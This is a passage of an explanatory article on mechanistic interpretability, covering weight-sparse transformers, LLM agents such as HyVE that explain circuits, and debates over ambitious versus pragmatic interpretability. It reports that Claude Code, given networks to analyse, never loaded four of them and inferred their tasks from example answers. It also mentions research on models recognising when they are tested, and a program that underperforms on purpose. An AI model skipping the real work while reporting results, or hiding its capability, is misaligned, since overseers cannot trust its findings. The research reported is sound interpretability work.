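Neel Nanda, a co-author, described this work as a "many month manual slog" in a post announcing the paper. But he also reported that the standard methods still worked at this size, which was not obvious beforehand.

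### Networks trained to be easier to explain

One way to reduce the work is to train networks whose parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made it harder for the network to spread one piece of information over many neurons.

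The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has nine connections between 12 nodes, counting each neuron and each value it reads or writes separately. One neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

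Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, much like the flat attention in the bracket-matching networks, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. But the average shrinks as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20. The network should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the whole network makes this mistake, and so do ordinary networks of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than an ablation on familiar inputs, because the explanation predicted errors outside the task used to find the circuit.

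The researchers spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Even these circuits are connected to the rest of the network. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that one can explain many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse networks one at a time, which is not true of ordinary networks.

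In exchange, the networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

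A sparse network also doesn't automatically explain the models people already use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse networks alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between their activations at every layer. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary network, which became much more likely to close a double quotation with a single mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

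### Agents as circuit explainers

Language models that can write and run code might do some of the labour instead. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE that examines a circuit one component at a time:

1. Record how the component's activations or attention vary with the input.
2. Propose a role for the component.
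3. Design and run an experiment that could refute the proposal, such as an ablation.
4. If it does, propose another role, up to a limit of three.

The researchers tested HyVE on 84 small transformers. Other researchers had made these by converting short programs into networks and retraining them to have more realistic weights, so the role of each of the 163 components was known. HyVE can run on different language models, and the researchers testing it tried four.

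| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right type of role for a component | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Score for describing components | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Network's task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores in the first row are less impressive than they look, because there were only five types of role and an agent that always chose the most common one would have scored 44%.

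The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they often failed to test those roles properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, yet almost half of its code failed. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones probably make fewer coding mistakes.

Better code won't help if an agent skips the experiment. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same language model. But it intervened on only 15 of the networks. It never loaded four others, and instead inferred their tasks from the example answers. Its descriptions of those four tasks may be right, but they give no evidence of how the networks perform them.

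The researchers also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it described eight correctly and two partly, and with GPT-5.4 it described six correctly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions for the small networks, it described one correctly, because it often treated signals that merely correlated with the answer as causes of it.

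All these tests gave the agent the circuit, so the scores don't measure its ability to find one. Finding the circuit was much of the work in GPT-2 Small and Chinchilla. Famous circuits are also poor test cases because the agent may have memorised them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 recites the GPT-2 Small circuit from memory.

### Why the cost might outgrow the model

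Researchers who doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model can argue from three premises:

1. Interactions between parts multiply faster than the parts do.
2. Small errors accumulate when one combines explanations of separate parts.
3. Each new mechanism requires a new idea.

If all three hold, the effort needed for a full explanation grows faster than the model, and people can't make up the difference by reusing earlier work.

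Chinchilla has about 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 Small (5,120 compared with 144), but about 1,270 times as many pairs of heads that could interact (13.1 million compared with 10,296). The number of possible groups of heads grows exponentially, as the number of regions can in the AlgZoo networks, and the complexity results described earlier suggest that there is no general shortcut for finding the smallest circuit.

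However, an explanation only has to cover the interactions that affect the behaviour, and nobody can calculate their number in advance. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that larger models tend to have larger circuits, although they often use the same algorithms and types of component. This supports the premise about interactions but weakens the premise about new ideas.

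Errors could accumulate when a behaviour depends on several mechanisms in a row. Suppose there are five, and the explanation of each preserves 87% of its effect. If the losses multiply, the combined explanation preserves only about half. They may not multiply, since errors in different directions partly cancel. But an explanation can be nearly right on ordinary sentences and wrong on slightly unusual ones, as happened with GPT-2 Small, so even if the errors cancel on average, the combined explanation may still predict rare failures poorly.

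The idea that a network uses trigonometry to add doesn't help anyone explain a network that counts letters. How much this matters depends on how long each explanation takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a large model contained 100,000 separate mechanisms. If each took one researcher a day to explain, explaining them all would take about 400 years of one person's work, which a large company could fund. If each took four months, it would take 33,000 years.

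Recognising motifs already seen in smaller models could reduce the work of explaining a larger one. Researchers first described induction heads in two-layer transformers, where these heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to whatever followed it. Wang and colleagues then found them in GPT-2 Small. Gao and colleagues hope that a catalogue of such motifs from sparse networks would show researchers what to look for in the most capable models. But recognising a motif does not always reveal its role in a particular behaviour. Induction heads normally help a model continue a repeated sequence, whereas in GPT-2 Small they help to mark "John" as a repeated name.

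Automation addresses the need for new ideas more directly, provided agents can supply them. But it could worsen the accumulation of errors if agents accept hypotheses they haven't tested properly.

Another objection is that tiny networks may be poor guides to large ones, because a network with 16 units has to use each unit for several purposes, while a larger one has room to keep them apart. The sparse networks offer some support for this, since their circuits became simpler when the same number of nonzero weights was spread over a wider network. But training constantly pushed those networks to use few connections, which ordinary training does not do. Chinchilla had plenty of room to keep purposes apart, and its heads still mixed an item's place in the list with the identity of its letter.

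Nanda guesses that mechanisms are messy in models of every size. One possible reason, suggested in the discussion under the same post, is that a model with several useful signals need not rely on only one. If Nanda is right, small networks, which are much faster to study, are reasonable guides to large ones.

### How much understanding to aim for

In late 2025, the Google DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla study gave up ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal. Under the approach described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team picks a problem that matters for safety and a measurable task that stands in for it, then tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. It uses more complex methods only if these fail.

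*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites research by Anthropic on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that someone is testing it. In that research, simple steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations, worked better than more complicated techniques. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

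The case for this approach is that partial knowledge can be useful. Someone who wants to change how GPT-2 Small picks names can start from the 26 heads without knowing what the MLPs do. Researchers can also use a measurable task to test whether an explanation helps with anything, which they can easily forget to check when their goal is complete understanding.

Critics object to how the approach selects research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods have overhead that simpler competitors don't, so only projects that beat a baseline continue, whether or not they produce any understanding. The analysis of modular addition would probably have failed such a test. The team behind the approach does allow curiosity-driven work, but recommends limiting the time spent on it and validating it on a measurable task.

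Supporters of the ambitious programme want explanations that leave out nothing important, since the omitted parts might cause behaviour that nobody has tested. In a post with the same title as its paper, the OpenAI team sets the goal of a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3. The team thinks such a model could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

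If the current ratio held, training a sparse model at that level would take as much compute as training 100 to 1,000 ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain the most capable models in full this way. They also acknowledge that such models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. One way they suggest to use less compute is to build a sparse counterpart that covers only an important part of a model's behaviour, such as deception. This would make the ambitious programme similar to the pragmatic one.

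Paul Christiano, who returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director in 2026, proposes to avoid the human labour altogether. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the Center's plan as two bets: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it in the first place. Christiano considers the first very likely and puts the second at "less than 50-50".

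Christiano hopes that an automatic search similar to training could find the explanations. His evidence is an analogy with mathematics, where people working by hand have discovered thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them. If discovering and explaining patterns stay about equally hard when a computer does both, the search for explanations could keep up with training.

Under this plan, not every mechanism would require a new human idea, because no person would need to understand the explanation. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes plays badly on purpose. The explanation would never include the statement that the program isn't trying, but it would give a lower estimate of the program's chance of winning in exactly those games. The Center wants to capture all the structure that a model has learned, including the growing number of interactions, by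 using more computation for larger models. It is prepared to drop any method that needs computation that grows faster than the computation used for training.

The analogy with mathematics has a weakness, because mathematicians tend to work on questions where they expect to make progress. The small networks don't yet give the bet much support either. Training a network with 432 parameters takes little computation, but nobody has fully explained the one in AlgZoo. That comparison isn't a fair test of the bet, since it sets an automatic search for behaviours against a mostly manual search for explanations. Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano also sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve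 months if the approach is going to fail.
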